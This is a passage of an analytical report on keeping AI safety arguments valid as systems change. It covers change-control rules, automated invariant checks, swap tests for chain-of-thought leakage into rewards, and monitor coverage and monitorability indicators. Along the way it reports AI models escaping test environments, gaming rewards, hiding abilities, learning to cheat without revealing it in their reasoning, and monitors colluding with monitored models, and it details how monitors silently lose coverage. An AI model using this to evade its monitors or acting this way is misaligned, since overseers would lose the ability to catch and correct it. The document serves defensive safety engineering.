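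The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined". The code gives several examples: one of the listed conditions occurs, the model's abilities change materially through further training or new tools, people start to use the model in a materially different way, or the model is involved in a serious incident. If a deliberate change by the developer makes the update necessary, the developer must finish the update before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

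Signing the code is voluntary, but it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for these developers began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce them.

Under the code, the coding-agent company would probably have to update its report before giving the agent a tool that releases code to customers. After the network change, however, the safety team had no grounds from March to June to believe that anything had undermined its justification, because nobody had told the team about the new route. A duty that begins when the company has reason to doubt its argument does not shorten the exposure interval before that point.

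The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes the opposite approach, letting medical device makers specify in advance which changes will not need a new application. The maker of a device cleared for sale generally needs a new clearance before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". For software that the maker regularly retrains, this could mean a new application for each important update. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test and release them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for such plans in December 2022, and the FDA completed its guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024.

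Suppose a program finds fractures in adults' X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the program still finds at least 95 percent of fractures in a fixed set of test images. Using the program on children would fall outside the plan, and the maker would have to ask whether that use needed a new clearance.

A table like Anthropic's lets engineers go ahead unless a change meets a listed condition, whereas a change control plan gives the maker prior approval only for listed changes and requires it to assess all others. The plan protects better against events that nobody foresaw, but assessing every unlisted change would take a lot of work at an AI company whose engineers make a great many changes a day. The plan also works only if engineers recognise that they are changing the system it covers.

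### Many small changes

Changes that are each too small to trigger a review can together invalidate a safety argument. Suppose the coding-agent company reviews any change that reduces monitor coverage by at least five percentage points. Three teams, working separately, each move 4 percent of the traffic to a route that the monitor does not read. None of these changes requires a review, but together they reduce coverage to 88 percent. The company now catches 79.2 percent of misconduct, less than the 80 percent it claims.

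Anthropic's 2025 condition about reinforcement learning doesn't account for cumulative growth, because it compares a new model only with the previous widely used model that the report covers. If three models in a row each had four times as many training episodes as the one before, none would reach the fivefold limit, but the third would have 64 times as many as the original model.

The obvious remedy is a cumulative limit, which counts all changes since the last full assessment. Measured against the original model, the second of those three models would already exceed the limit, at 16 times. Anthropic's condition about reasoning ability works this way, because it compares every later model with Opus 4. When Anthropic made Opus 4.6 the new point of comparison in February 2026, the accumulated change was reset to zero. That was reasonable because Anthropic had assessed Opus 4.6 afresh, but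 only updating the name in the table would not have justified the reset.

The FDA's guidance on ordinary device changes takes the same approach. A manufacturer should compare a modified device with the version the agency most recently cleared, and consider the combined effect of all changes since then.

Anthropic exempted small rounds of fine-tuning, or "patches", that use less than 5 percent of the model's original fine-tuning compute, provided that it does not expect them to change the model's behaviour. Ten patches of 4 percent would each fall under the limit but together use 40 percent. However, the exemption applies only to patches made to a model that Anthropic has already evaluated, so on a strict reading it covers only the first patch, because the patched model has not itself been evaluated. An explicit limit on the patches' combined compute would be safer.

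A cumulative limit on each measurement is not enough when the safety claim depends on several measurements combined. The coding-agent company might require at least 90 percent coverage and at least 85 percent recall. If both fell to those limits, it would catch 76.5 percent of misconduct, and its claim would be false even though both requirements were met. So it should also set a minimum for the share of misconduct it catches overall.

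That works for quantities that can be multiplied together, but nobody knows how to combine a new tool, a round of fine-tuning and a change in the grading model into one total. An expiry date avoids this problem because the argument lapses after a fixed period unless somebody reassesses it, whether or not anything has changed. It also covers changes that nobody recorded.

The expiry period is hard to choose. In the simple model with ten premises and the lower rate of breakage, the chance that all ten still hold falls to one half after about three and a half weeks. Repeating the full assessment that often would be impractical, so an expiry date works best as a backup to faster ways of finding individual failures.

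Anthropic's October 2024 policy combined the two remedies by calling for a new comprehensive assessment if six months had passed since the last one or if effective compute had grown more than fourfold. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* records a critic's objection that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether either limit had been passed. The critic would have preferred a firm commitment to a full assessment every six months.

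The original policy required evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one set three days late. It said that the delay had allowed better testing and that it was extending the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Three days probably made little difference to safety, and a hurried evaluation may be worse than a late one, but the company loosened the requirement after failing to meet it.

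The blogger thezvi expects this to happen with risk thresholds generally. He predicts that if a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless, the developer will rewrite the threshold or find a way around it. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since a rule that nobody could relax would have to be lenient from the start. But he wants a much higher bar for changes that a company proposes because it is about to break the rule.

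Anthropic's procedure for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy could help. The board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, and the company publishes a record of the changes. But the table of invalidation conditions was in the risk reports, not in the policy, so Anthropic could leave the table out in April 2026 without going through that procedure.

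## Executable invariants: turning premises into checks that run

An invalidation condition helps only if somebody notices the event it describes. An executable invariant is a premise written as a test that runs automatically on each change or during operation, with a set response when the test fails. If the coding-agent company had used one for monitor coverage, the infrastructure team that moved the agent's traffic in March would have learned of the problem the same day, even if it had never opened the safety case.

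### What a check has to specify

A safety case can state that the monitor reads all of the agent's traffic and leave the details open, but an engineer who turns this premise into a check has to make six decisions about those details.

| Part | A possible choice for monitor coverage |
|---|---|
| Condition | The monitor reads a large enough share of the agent's commands |
| Data | A count from the machines that carry out the commands, and a count from the monitor's records |
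| When it runs | Every hour, and before any change to the network's routing |
| Tolerance | A warning below 95 percent and a failure below 89 percent |
| Owner | A named engineer on the safety team |
| Response | After a warning, the owner investigates; after a failure, the agent takes no new work and the company suspends its safety claim |

The total command count has to come from a point that traffic passes through even when it bypasses the monitor. Suppose the engineer had made the easy mistake of taking both counts from the monitor's own records, comparing the commands that reached the monitor with those it read. When 30 percent of the traffic stopped reaching the monitor in March, those commands would have disappeared from both counts, and the check would have kept showing full coverage.

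The check also needs a tolerance, because a monitor usually reads commands a little late and the two hourly counts will rarely match exactly. A check that required a 100 percent match would fail constantly, and staff would learn to ignore it. The 89 percent limit comes from the monitor's safety contract. Below it, the company can no longer claim to catch 80 percent of misconduct.

During training, the way a check responds can affect what the model learns. After its models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model is trying to escape its test environment. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic modified the version it uses in reinforcement learning to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. If the model lost its reward whenever the classifier ended a task early, it could learn to escape in ways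 the classifier does not recognise, much as the model OpenAI penalised learned to cheat without writing about it.

The owner has to decide what each failure means, and may decide wrongly. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, which left the tasks in use too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

### From program assertions to safety contracts

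Alan Turing described the underlying idea in *Checking a Large Routine* in 1949. He proposed that a programmer write down definite statements about what should be true at particular points in a program. Somebody else could check the statements one at a time, and the correctness of the whole program would follow from them. In the late 1960s, Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed this into a mathematical method for proving programs correct. In everyday programming, an assertion is now a line of code that tests a condition while the program runs and reports an error if the condition is false.

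One such line might have caught a training bug at Anthropic in 2026. The company had made a dataset of conversations in which an AI assistant misbehaves and then reports what it did. Only the assistant's report was supposed to count in training, but a bug gave full weight to all of the assistant's turns, according to a passage of the August risk report that thezvi quotes. An early version of the model behind Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 therefore learned the misbehaviour too. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from a point before the model had seen the dataset. If the dataset labelled the misbehaving turns, an assertion that each of them had a weight of zero would have stopped the run at the start.

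In the 1980s Bertrand Meyer extended assertions to the relationships between parts of a program, and called the method design by contract. A precondition is what a routine requires of the code that calls it, a postcondition is what the routine guarantees in return, and an invariant is a condition that every operation must leave true. In a 1997 article on Ariane 5, Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Meyer argued that the routine that converted the horizontal bias should have had a precondition limiting its size. They thought this would probably have prevented the crash. It would have done so only if somebody had checked the precondition against the new trajectory or run the code on that trajectory, and nobody on the project did either.

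A premise in a safety argument often concerns several programs and several teams, so an assertion inside one routine cannot test it. *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, 2018) applies the idea to whole systems in service. Its safety contracts record thresholds, which engineers compare with operational data to find where the system departs from the designers' assumptions. For instance, an airline could compare the failures its mechanics record in the braking computer's validity monitor with the limit set in the contract.

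### Making the violation impossible

The surest way to protect a premise is to build the system so that ordinary work cannot make it false. The coding-agent company could have set up its network to refuse any connection from the agent that bypassed the monitor. The new route would then have failed as soon as the infrastructure team tried it, and the team would have had to find out why instead of losing coverage without noticing.

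Anthropic has a practical reason for preferring this approach to human supervision. Claude Code used to rely heavily on users approving its actions, but Anthropic found that users approved about 93 percent of requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. The company has since put most of its engineering effort in this area into containment, which uses isolated environments and controls on network traffic to limit what the agent can do. It adds that many of its most surprising security failures also occurred in containment.

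The default setting strongly affects whether an oversight gets noticed. In 2026 Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless somebody has allowed it. If an engineer forgets to configure a new service, it is cut off and its users will soon report the problem. The same oversight would leave the service exposed if traffic were allowed by default, and nobody would have a reason to complain.

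This kind of barrier still depends on settings that engineers can edit, and exceptions to it tend to accumulate. The company therefore also has to check that the barrier is in place.

### Tests on every code change

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes a practice it calls "invariant testing". When engineers submit new infrastructure code, automated tests check that it does not break certain security rules. For example, if two machines should not be able to send each other traffic, a test checks that they can't.

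An engineer could write such a test by sending a message from the first machine to the second and passing the change if nothing arrives. But nothing would arrive if the first machine were switched off, either, so the test should also send a message from it to a machine that is allowed to receive it, and fail if that message doesn't arrive. The test should try several kinds of connection, because a firewall can block one and leave another open.

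Unlike code review, the test doesn't require anyone to foresee how the rule might be broken. A new router, a tidied-up list of permissions or a configuration file copied from another project could connect the two machines, and the same test would catch all three. Anthropic also has a Claude model review code changes for mismatches between their stated purpose and their actual effects. That review covers a wider range of problems, but it relies on the model to predict what a change will do, while the test checks the actual result.

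Anthropic runs these tests "where appropriate", and its account of them concerns infrastructure code, but the faults that exposed chains of thought to reward were in the configuration of training tasks. Some changes also never pass through a company's own code. For example, the environment in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems belonged to another organisation. According to thezvi, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times before a retrospective search revealed it.

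Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cybersecurity evaluations without internet access by default, and to verify the configuration before every evaluation. The simplest check would be a program inside the test environment that tries to reach a public website and cancels the evaluation if it succeeds. This check would have detected internet access on the first of the 141,006 occasions. Because it runs before each evaluation rather than on each code change, it works regardless of who altered the environment or whether they told anyone.

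### Proofs that a machine repeats after each change

A mathematical proof can cover all possible inputs to a program, while a test tries only some of them. But a proof normally applies to one version of the code, and the next edit may invalidate it. Amazon's engineers dealt with this by having a machine repeat the proof whenever the code changes.

*Continuous Formal Verification of Amazon s2n* (Chudnov, Collins and colleagues, 2018) describes automated proofs about s2n, Amazon's open-source version of the protocol that encrypts connections between browsers and websites. One of the proofs concerns HMAC, a calculation that lets a recipient confirm that nobody has altered a message. Engineers wrote a short mathematical specification of what HMAC should compute. A tool translates the real code into a formula, and a solver searches for an input on which the formula and the specification give different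 results. If no such input exists, the code computes HMAC as specified. If an edit introduces a difference, the proof fails and the engineers find out before they release the new version.

The proof compares results and does not depend on how the code computes them, so engineers can often rewrite a routine to make it faster and the machine will re-establish the proof with little or no help. This makes the method workable for software that changes frequently, because a proof that a specialist had to repair by hand after each edit would soon be out of date.

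The proof covers only what the specification mentions. In 2015, before Amazon had the HMAC proof, Martin Albrecht and Kenneth Paterson showed that an attacker could learn something about encrypted messages from the time s2n took to process them. Code can compute the right answer and still leak information through its timing, so Amazon's engineers needed a separate analysis of timing.

The coding-agent company's network routing rules would be a good subject for a proof, because they are precise and the property is easy to define: every path from the agent to the outside passes through the monitor. A proof would cover routes that nobody had thought to test. The company could not do the same for "the agent does not sabotage anything", because nobody knows how to write that as a specification.

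### Safety performance indicators

Some premises concern how a system behaves in service, so engineers have to keep measuring them. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) defines an indicator as a metric with a threshold over a stated exposure, such as a number of flight hours. Indicators relevant to safety are called safety performance indicators, and aviation has long used them. The paper links each one to the claims, assumptions and evidence it bears on, so that engineers can tell from a bad reading which part of the safety case is in doubt.

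One example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway, using a camera and a neural network to judge its position. The safety target is at most one accidental departure from the side of the runway per million taxiing operations. An indicator counts these departures and compares them with the limit.

Counting runway departures alone would be a very slow way to find a problem. Even after three million operations without a departure, an engineer could be only 95 percent confident that the true rate was below one in a million. Denney and Pai therefore put indicators on the safeguards as well. One safeguard switches off the neural network when the network can no longer judge the aircraft's position reliably, and its indicator counts how often the switch-off fails. These failures should be much more common than departures, so the count gives an earlier warning.

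Denney and Pai designed the method with practical drift in mind, Scott Snook's term for the gradual departure from procedure. An airport that wants to use its runway more might let the aircraft stray further from the centre line, or delay the switch-off. In clear weather nothing goes wrong, and the new practice seems safer the longer this continues. An indicator on the safeguard would show that it was working less well, even without an accident. Denney and Pai also want to use the measurements to recalculate the level of risk, since some safeguards may be stricter than necessary. Their software is preliminary and their numbers are illustrations, so the method has not yet been shown to work in regular use.

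They also show how to adapt an indicator to particular conditions. If a tenth of all taxiing takes place on a wet runway at dusk with poor visibility, they set the limit for those conditions at one departure in 100,000 operations. This limit needs care because it gives one set of conditions the whole allowance of one departure in a million operations. If ten equally common sets of conditions each had the same limit, the total could reach ten in a million.

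An indicator would suit the coding agent's monitor, whose recall can fall without anyone noticing. In a pilot evaluation that Anthropic reported in February 2026, one of its monitors flagged 91 percent of 187 artificial examples of subtle misconduct. To turn such a result into an indicator, a company would have to repeat the measurement on a schedule and decide in advance which results require action.

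Suppose the coding-agent company plants 50 new examples of misconduct in the agent's records every week. With a recall of 90 percent, the monitor will flag 45 of them on average. If it flags fewer than 40, the owner must investigate. While recall stays at 90 percent, this will happen by chance in about 1 percent of weeks, or once every two years. If recall falls to 70 percent, there is a 92 percent chance that the first week's count will trigger an investigation. If recall falls only to 85 percent, the chance is about 12 percent a week, and the company will need about eight weeks on average to notice. To notice sooner, it could plant more examples, which would take more work, or raise the threshold, which would cause more false alarms.

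### The chain-of-thought premise as an equation

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report described the classic way of training a reasoning model as keeping the reasoning text "isolated from model finetuning". Claude Opus 4 did not strictly meet that standard. Engineers have to decide what "isolated" means before they can test whether a model meets it.

For rewards, the meaning can be exact. Let R(x, c, y) be the reward for an attempt with prompt x, chain of thought c and output y, where the output includes the model's actions as well as its answer. The invariant is:

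R(x, c, y) = R(x, c′, y) for every c′

If an engineer replaces the chain of thought with any other text but keeps the prompt and the output, the reward must stay the same. Good reasoning can still raise the reward by leading to a better output, because the equation rules out only direct dependence on the reasoning text.

Writing the premise this way exposes questions that the sentence in the safety case left unclear. Some developers deduct points for long chains of thought to save computing time, which breaks the equation. A company could ban the deduction, or allow it by requiring c′ to be as long as c, so that the reward may depend on the length of the reasoning but not on its content. Filters on transcripts assign no reward, so they need a separate rule. This can be the same equation, with R standing for the filter's decision to keep or discard a transcript.

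### The swap test

Redwood Research proposed a way to test this at scale, after Anthropic disclosed its leaks:

1. Take a random attempt from training.
2. Change the chain of thought and leave everything else as it was.
3. Run the reward code again.
4. See whether the reward has changed by more than it would if the same attempt were simply scored twice.

The last step matters because grading models are not perfectly consistent. When a simple program calculates the reward, for instance by counting passed tests, any change in the reward for the same attempt reveals a fault. A grading model may give the same essay a 7 one time and an 8 the next, so the engineer has to score some unchanged attempts repeatedly to learn how much the grader varies.

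Suppose a grader uses a ten-point scale, and repeated scores for the same attempt have a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.7. If the grader can read the chain of thought, replacing innocent reasoning with a plan to cheat might lower the score by three points. That is more than four standard deviations, so a drop this large after a single swap would be good evidence of a leak.

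The engineer should choose a c′ containing the kind of text a grader would be most likely to punish, because a grader that reads the chain of thought may give two dull ones the same score. This also helps with a possibility that still concerned Redwood after OpenAI's investigation, that a grader lowered its scores only in the rare attempts where the model mentioned wanting power. In ordinary training data, that effect would be lost among thousands of unaffected attempts. In a swap test, the engineer can put a wish for power into every c′ and see the effect each time. But she can test only the motives she thinks of, while the equation covers every possible text.

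Very small effects are harder to detect. If access to the reasoning changed the average score by 0.1 points, the engineer would need about 450 pairs of scores for the difference to reach three standard errors. The ratio that Redwood Research wants OpenAI to publish would be a natural way to set the tolerance, because it compares the effect of the reasoning with the overall variation in rewards. Redwood gives one ten-thousandth as an example. If rewards had a standard deviation of two points, that ratio would mean an average change of 0.0002 points, and the engineer would need more than 100 million pairs to detect it.

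She can avoid the statistics by testing whether the reward code has access to the reasoning, instead of whether the reasoning influences the score. She adds a unique random string to the chain of thought and searches for it in everything the reward code receives. If the string is there, the reward code can read the reasoning. OpenAI's graders would have failed this test, although their access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores. However, if another model summarises the whole attempt for the grader, the summary may omit the string but keep the substance of the reasoning. A swap test that repeats the summary as well as the scoring could still detect that, so it is worth running both tests.

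### How many attempts to test

When engineers test randomly chosen attempts, their chance of finding a leak depends on how common leaks are. If a share p of attempts leak, the chance that none of n random attempts leaks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table assumes that the test detects every leak in the attempts it checks.

| Share of attempts that leak | Chance that 100 random attempts miss the fault | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
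|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% | 36 |
| 0.1% | 90% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 99% | About 30,000 |

The first row is Anthropic's April estimate for Claude Mythos Preview. The middle row is the level that Anthropic's new controls are meant to stay below, according to Webull. The last row is the upper limit for the smaller of the two errors in Claude Opus 4.6. For rare faults, the number in the last column is roughly three divided by the share that leak.

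A person could read 36 attempts in an afternoon but could not feasibly read 30,000. A machine could run that many swap tests, since scoring a finished attempt usually takes much less computation than producing one. Redwood Research also suggests concentrating some checks on the most influential parts of training, such as the end, where the smaller Opus 4.6 error was mostly found. If all the leaks fell within the last 5 percent of training, they would be 20 times as common there as in the whole run, so about 1,500 attempts from that part would be enough.

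The same arithmetic shows how much evidence is needed to claim that leaks are rare. If 3,000 random attempts contain no leak, a company can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.1 percent of attempts leak, but only until engineers add new tasks.

### Testing every environment

Developers organise reinforcement learning into environments, each combining a set of tasks with the reward code that scores them. Leaks come from code, so they tend to cluster in particular environments, whereas random sampling treats them as scattered by chance. If the reward code in one environment can read the chain of thought, it can usually do so in every attempt there, while the reward code in another environment may be sound.

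Suppose a company has 3,000 environments, and one faulty environment supplies 0.01 percent of all attempts. Engineers would have to test 30,000 randomly sampled attempts to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. If they instead tested one attempt from each environment, they would be certain to find it within 3,000 tests. Small faulty environments are then as easy to find as large ones, because every environment gets the same number of tests.

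Engineers can also test each environment before training starts. Redwood points out that a random audit is harder at that stage, because the company may not yet have a representative sample of its environments. Testing every environment avoids this problem. The company can require each environment to pass before it is used in training, so the engineer who built a failing one can fix it while she still remembers the code.

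One attempt per environment may miss a fault that appears only in unusual circumstances. For example, a program might pass the whole record to the grader only when an attempt runs out of time. Engineers should therefore include some attempts that failed, ran too long or used several tools. Five attempts per environment would require 15,000 tests, still half as many as random sampling.

### Withholding the reasoning from the reward code

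A company can do better by never giving the chain of thought to the reward code. If the training system passes on only the prompt and the output, the reward becomes R(x, y), and the invariant holds for every c′, including texts no tester would think of. This also rules out effects too small for any swap test to detect.

Some program still has to separate the reasoning from the output. If the model doesn't mark where its reasoning ends, a badly written program might treat all of the reasoning as part of the answer. The string search is a good test of this program, and it only has to test one program instead of thousands of pieces of reward code. Separation doesn't help when a model reasons in the answer itself, as Anthropic's models sometimes do.

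Anthropic moved in this direction in April 2026. It had been producing environments faster than its systems and staff could vet them, and it had traced the leaks to several misconfigurations in the software that runs the environments. It froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt that software. Rewards and environments must now conform to a common specification, with technical measures to reduce the risk of training on the chain of thought. Repaired environments needed a new certificate before they could return to training. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

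A month's freeze disrupts a company that trains models continuously far more than Redwood's estimate of a couple of weeks of one person's work would. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Anthropic repaired much more than the leaks, but it suggests that the check would have taken little work if somebody had built it before there were so many environments.

Anthropic's target still allows some leaks. A strict separation in a single shared program would justify a stronger claim. Until a company has that separation, it also needs the tests.

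### OpenAI's automated scan

Outsiders know about the automated scan that exposed OpenAI's leaks largely from the company's May 2026 disclosure and Redwood Research's review. The review does not explain how the scan works or report how often it raises false alarms or misses leaks. The scan might search the graders' inputs for reasoning text, rerun the graders with altered text, or inspect each environment's settings, and each method would miss different faults.

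It also doesn't say when the scan runs, and mentions only the search of past runs. Redwood hopes the system will prevent similar mistakes, and thinks it plausible that the system will reliably solve this particular problem at OpenAI. Whether it does will depend on the timing, because a scan before training can keep a faulty environment out. This would be especially valuable to OpenAI, which has relied partly on the chain of thought to make its agents monitorable.

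A scan during training limits the damage because developers regularly save copies of the model and can go back to one from before the fault. Anthropic did this for a different problem in February 2026, when it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards. It discarded three days of training and changed the environments before resuming. A scan after training comes too late for this if the company has already released the model or used its transcripts to train another. OpenAI was in this position when it found its affected graders, and it had to investigate what the models might have learned.

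## Which premises a running check can and cannot protect

A program can search for a planted string to establish whether reward code reads the chain of thought, but no program can establish whether a government relies too heavily on a model's advice. Before building checks, a company therefore has to sort its premises into those a program can test directly, those it can test only through a proxy (something measurable that usually accompanies the premise), and those that need a person's judgement.

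### Eight premises, sorted

The table sorts eight simplified premises from the conditions Anthropic published in 2025 and the checklist METR sent the company during its review. They are a selection, so the number in each group does not show how common that kind of premise is.

| Premise | Source | What a machine can measure | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward acts directly on the chain of thought | METR | Whether a string planted in the reasoning reaches the reward code | Direct |
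| METR can read the model's raw reasoning, not a summary | METR | Whether the text METR receives matches the text the model wrote | Direct |
| Anthropic has audited every widely used model | Anthropic | Whether each model in service is on the list of audited models | Direct |
| The chain of thought does not look misleadingly innocent | METR | A monitorability score | Proxy |
| The model is not hiding its abilities | Anthropic | Whether scores on risky tasks fall during fine-tuning | Proxy |
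| Many people can see what the model does | Anthropic | How many staff open its records | Proxy |
| Human experts still take part in critical safety research | Anthropic | How many reviews they complete | Judgement |
| METR has all the essential information about the model | METR | Nothing useful | Judgement |

The reward premise is the best suited to a direct test, because the reward code either receives the reasoning or doesn't. The premise that METR has access to raw reasoning can also be tested directly. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic's interface can return a model's full reasoning, a summary of it, or neither, so a change of setting could make this premise false. A program inside Anthropic could compare what the model wrote with what METR received. METR could not run this test alone, because a good summary can read like raw reasoning.

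A program can test the audit premise by calculating a fingerprint of each model in service, a short code that changes if any of the weights change, and looking it up in a list of audited models. A match shows only that an audit took place. A person must judge whether the audit could have found a dangerous goal. Part of Anthropic's exemption for small patches also needs judgement, because somebody has to decide whether a patch is likely to change the model's behaviour. The program should therefore treat any unlisted fingerprint as a failure until a named person approves the exemption.

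A running check can protect only one of the two premises about reasoning text. A company can confirm that METR sees every word, but *Beyond Training* points out that current evidence does not establish that the words reflect the computation behind the model's answer. The best available substitute for checking this second premise is a monitorability score. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test datasets and the code that calculates the score in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so other companies can run the test.

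A program can also compare a model's scores at successive points in fine-tuning and raise an alarm if the scores peak early and then decline. But a model that had underperformed from the start would show no decline. Anthropic thought hiding abilities would help a model achieve few of its goals, since people give an unreliable model less to do. METR disagreed, because a model might hide its abilities while waiting for a better opportunity.

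Anthropic's visibility condition is that at least 25 technical staff have a meaningful view of what the model does in risky settings. Counting the people with permission to read the records would be a poor measure of this, because 200 people might have permission and only three use it. Counting the people who opened records in the past month would be better, but it still wouldn't show whether they understood what they read.

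It is less clear whether a running check can protect the premise about safety research. Anthropic would consider this premise broken if models did nearly all the work in a critical area and no expert routinely reviewed that work closely enough to spot serious problems. A company could plant errors in the models' work and count how many the experts found, which would be a useful proxy for how closely they review it. But people would still have to decide which areas are critical and which errors are serious, and these decisions largely determine the result.

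METR's last premise is that nobody withheld anything researchers would consider essential to judging the model's dangerous abilities. A program can confirm that Anthropic delivered every file on a list, but only a person who understands the model can judge whether the list omits something essential.

### Premises that nobody wrote down

Somebody has to identify a premise before anyone can write a check for it, even if a machine could test it directly. A long list of passing checks may also discourage people from looking for premises the list omits. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that have become bureaucratic exercises in confirming a conclusion, and running checks could become the same kind of exercise.

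Software can help by proposing rules. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes TrainCheck, a tool that records what happens in sound training runs. It looks for relationships that always hold, works out the conditions under which they hold, and then checks new runs for violations.

One example is BLOOM, a language model that Hugging Face trained in 2022 on 384 processors over three and a half months. Most of the model's layers were split between processors, but some were small enough for each processor to keep a full copy. These copies should have stayed identical, but a bug applied one step of the training calculation only to the first processor's copy, so they drifted apart. The usual measures of training progress looked normal, and the error went unnoticed for 10 days. Checking during training that the copies matched would have exposed it.

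TrainCheck can miss a violated safety premise. If grading models had been reading the chain of thought in all of the example runs, the tool would have had no reason to treat this as an error. People also have to sort through the rules that such tools produce. *Assert Use in GitHub Projects* (Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues) describes an earlier comparison on 25 units of code, in which an automatic tool produced more valid assertions than the programmers had written. However, it missed some of theirs, and about a third of its suggestions were wrong or irrelevant.

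### When a proxy passes and the premise fails

Suppose a company never passes a chain of thought to its reward code. The string search and the swap test both pass. Training on outputs can still change the reasoning, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the outputs. If the reward code penalises answers that mention a shortcut, the model may also stop mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning.

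Redwood Research reports that researchers have observed this kind of spillover, and considers it very plausible that spillover affects the monitorability of OpenAI's models more than the small amount of accidental grading did. It therefore thinks AI companies and outside activists would be mistaken to focus too much on keeping rewards away from the chain of thought.

An ordinary training setting may have a similar effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these, but the models learned to do so during reinforcement learning. One run used a KL penalty, a common setting that discourages a model from moving far from its starting behaviour. The model's reasoning did not match its cheating in that run, but it did in a run without the penalty.

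The effect may occur because the penalty usually applies to every token, which keeps the reasoning close to the original model's benign text while the reward changes the model's actions. Two runs are too few to show how general the effect is. But an engineer might turn on this penalty just to keep training stable, and no test of the reward code would reveal the consequence.

The premise that the reward code never reads the chain of thought is therefore separate from the premise that the chain of thought shows what the model is doing, and a company needs a separate check for each. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides the subject further into a chain of five conditions, each with its own indicator. One condition, that the monitor catches harm, can fail because the monitor is weak or because it colludes with the model it watches. If several indicators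 worsen together, the earliest failed condition in the chain shows where monitoring first failed.

The monitorability score can also miss the rare loss that Redwood Research worried about at OpenAI, in which a model stops mentioning a wish for power. The score is the share of misconduct that a monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone. If these are 90 and 95 percent, the score is 0.855. If the monitor then misses one more case of misconduct in every thousand, the score falls only to 0.854, a drop too small for anyone to investigate.

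A monitorability test can detect larger losses. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. A company that runs this test needs to decide beforehand how large a fall in the score is acceptable, what to do if it falls further, and when to repeat the test. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* warns that changes to training procedures or data sources, as well as continued scaling, could weaken monitorability, so each is a good reason to run the test again.

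Computer hardware provides a simpler example of a proxy that passes when it should fail. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) examines processors that silently produce wrong results during the training of language models. Processors that passed general stress tests often failed on particular training data. ByteDance now reruns the exact workload and data that triggered a failure, and it has dealt with 40 incidents this way. Tests of a monitor should likewise use planted misconduct that looks like the agent's actual work. The processor faults also often appeared with age, so a check that ran only when engineers changed the code would have missed them.

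### Checks that stop working

A check can fail as silently as the safeguard it protects. An engineer may disable it to get an urgent release out and forget to turn it back on. After a file format changes, the check may search a field that is now empty. In the 69 software projects that Casalnuovo and colleagues studied, developers later changed or deleted about 65 percent of the assertions they had added. Many of these edits were probably sensible, but they show how much maintenance checks can need. Jiang and colleagues consider it impractical to write and maintain rules for training by hand because the underlying software changes so quickly.

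The best protection is to plant known violations regularly and confirm that the check detects them. *torchtest2* (2026) compares testing tools this way, by putting silent bugs into healthy models and measuring which tools detect them. For the reward-code premise, engineers could keep a deliberately faulty environment in which the grader reads the reasoning, and submit it for approval every week, knowing that the check is broken if it approves the environment. They would also need to keep this environment out of real training, perhaps with a label that makes the training program reject it but that the check cannot read.

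With a weekly trial, a check that fails completely stays broken for at most a week, and for half a week on average. Without such trials, engineers can't tell whether a check has raised no alarm because the premise holds or because the check no longer works.

The planted violations have to resemble the real problem. METR advised Anthropic to test its monitors on models deliberately trained to misbehave, or on incidents people had already found. METR also considered using its own collection of misbehaviour records, but decided after consulting Anthropic's researchers that this would reveal little, because the records did not closely match what the monitors were meant to detect.

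Planted violations will not reveal a new system that the check does not cover. To find one, the company needs a list of systems that somebody keeps complete for another reason. Billing records are a good choice, because a team that runs agents has to pay for computing. A program could compare the services in the bills with those that send records to the monitor. In the coding-agent example, an accountant eventually discovered the gap by looking at the monitor's bill, but a program could have made the comparison every day.

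### False alarms and harmful responses

People stop paying attention to a check when most of its alarms are false. In the simple model of ten premises, each with a 2 percent chance of breaking in a week, a premise breaks about once every five weeks. If each premise is checked every hour, there are 8,400 runs in that time. If 1 percent of those runs raise a false alarm, staff will receive about 84 false alarms for each real failure. Reducing that to about one would require a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent.

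Few statistical measures are that reliable. Jiang and colleagues found that developers who watch general measures of training progress have trouble telling errors from normal fluctuation. The researchers had expected their own rules to need probabilities too, because training is partly random, but they found that much of the randomness disappears when a tool checks more specific behaviour. For example, a tool can determine whether two copies of a layer match even if nobody can predict how quickly the model will improve.

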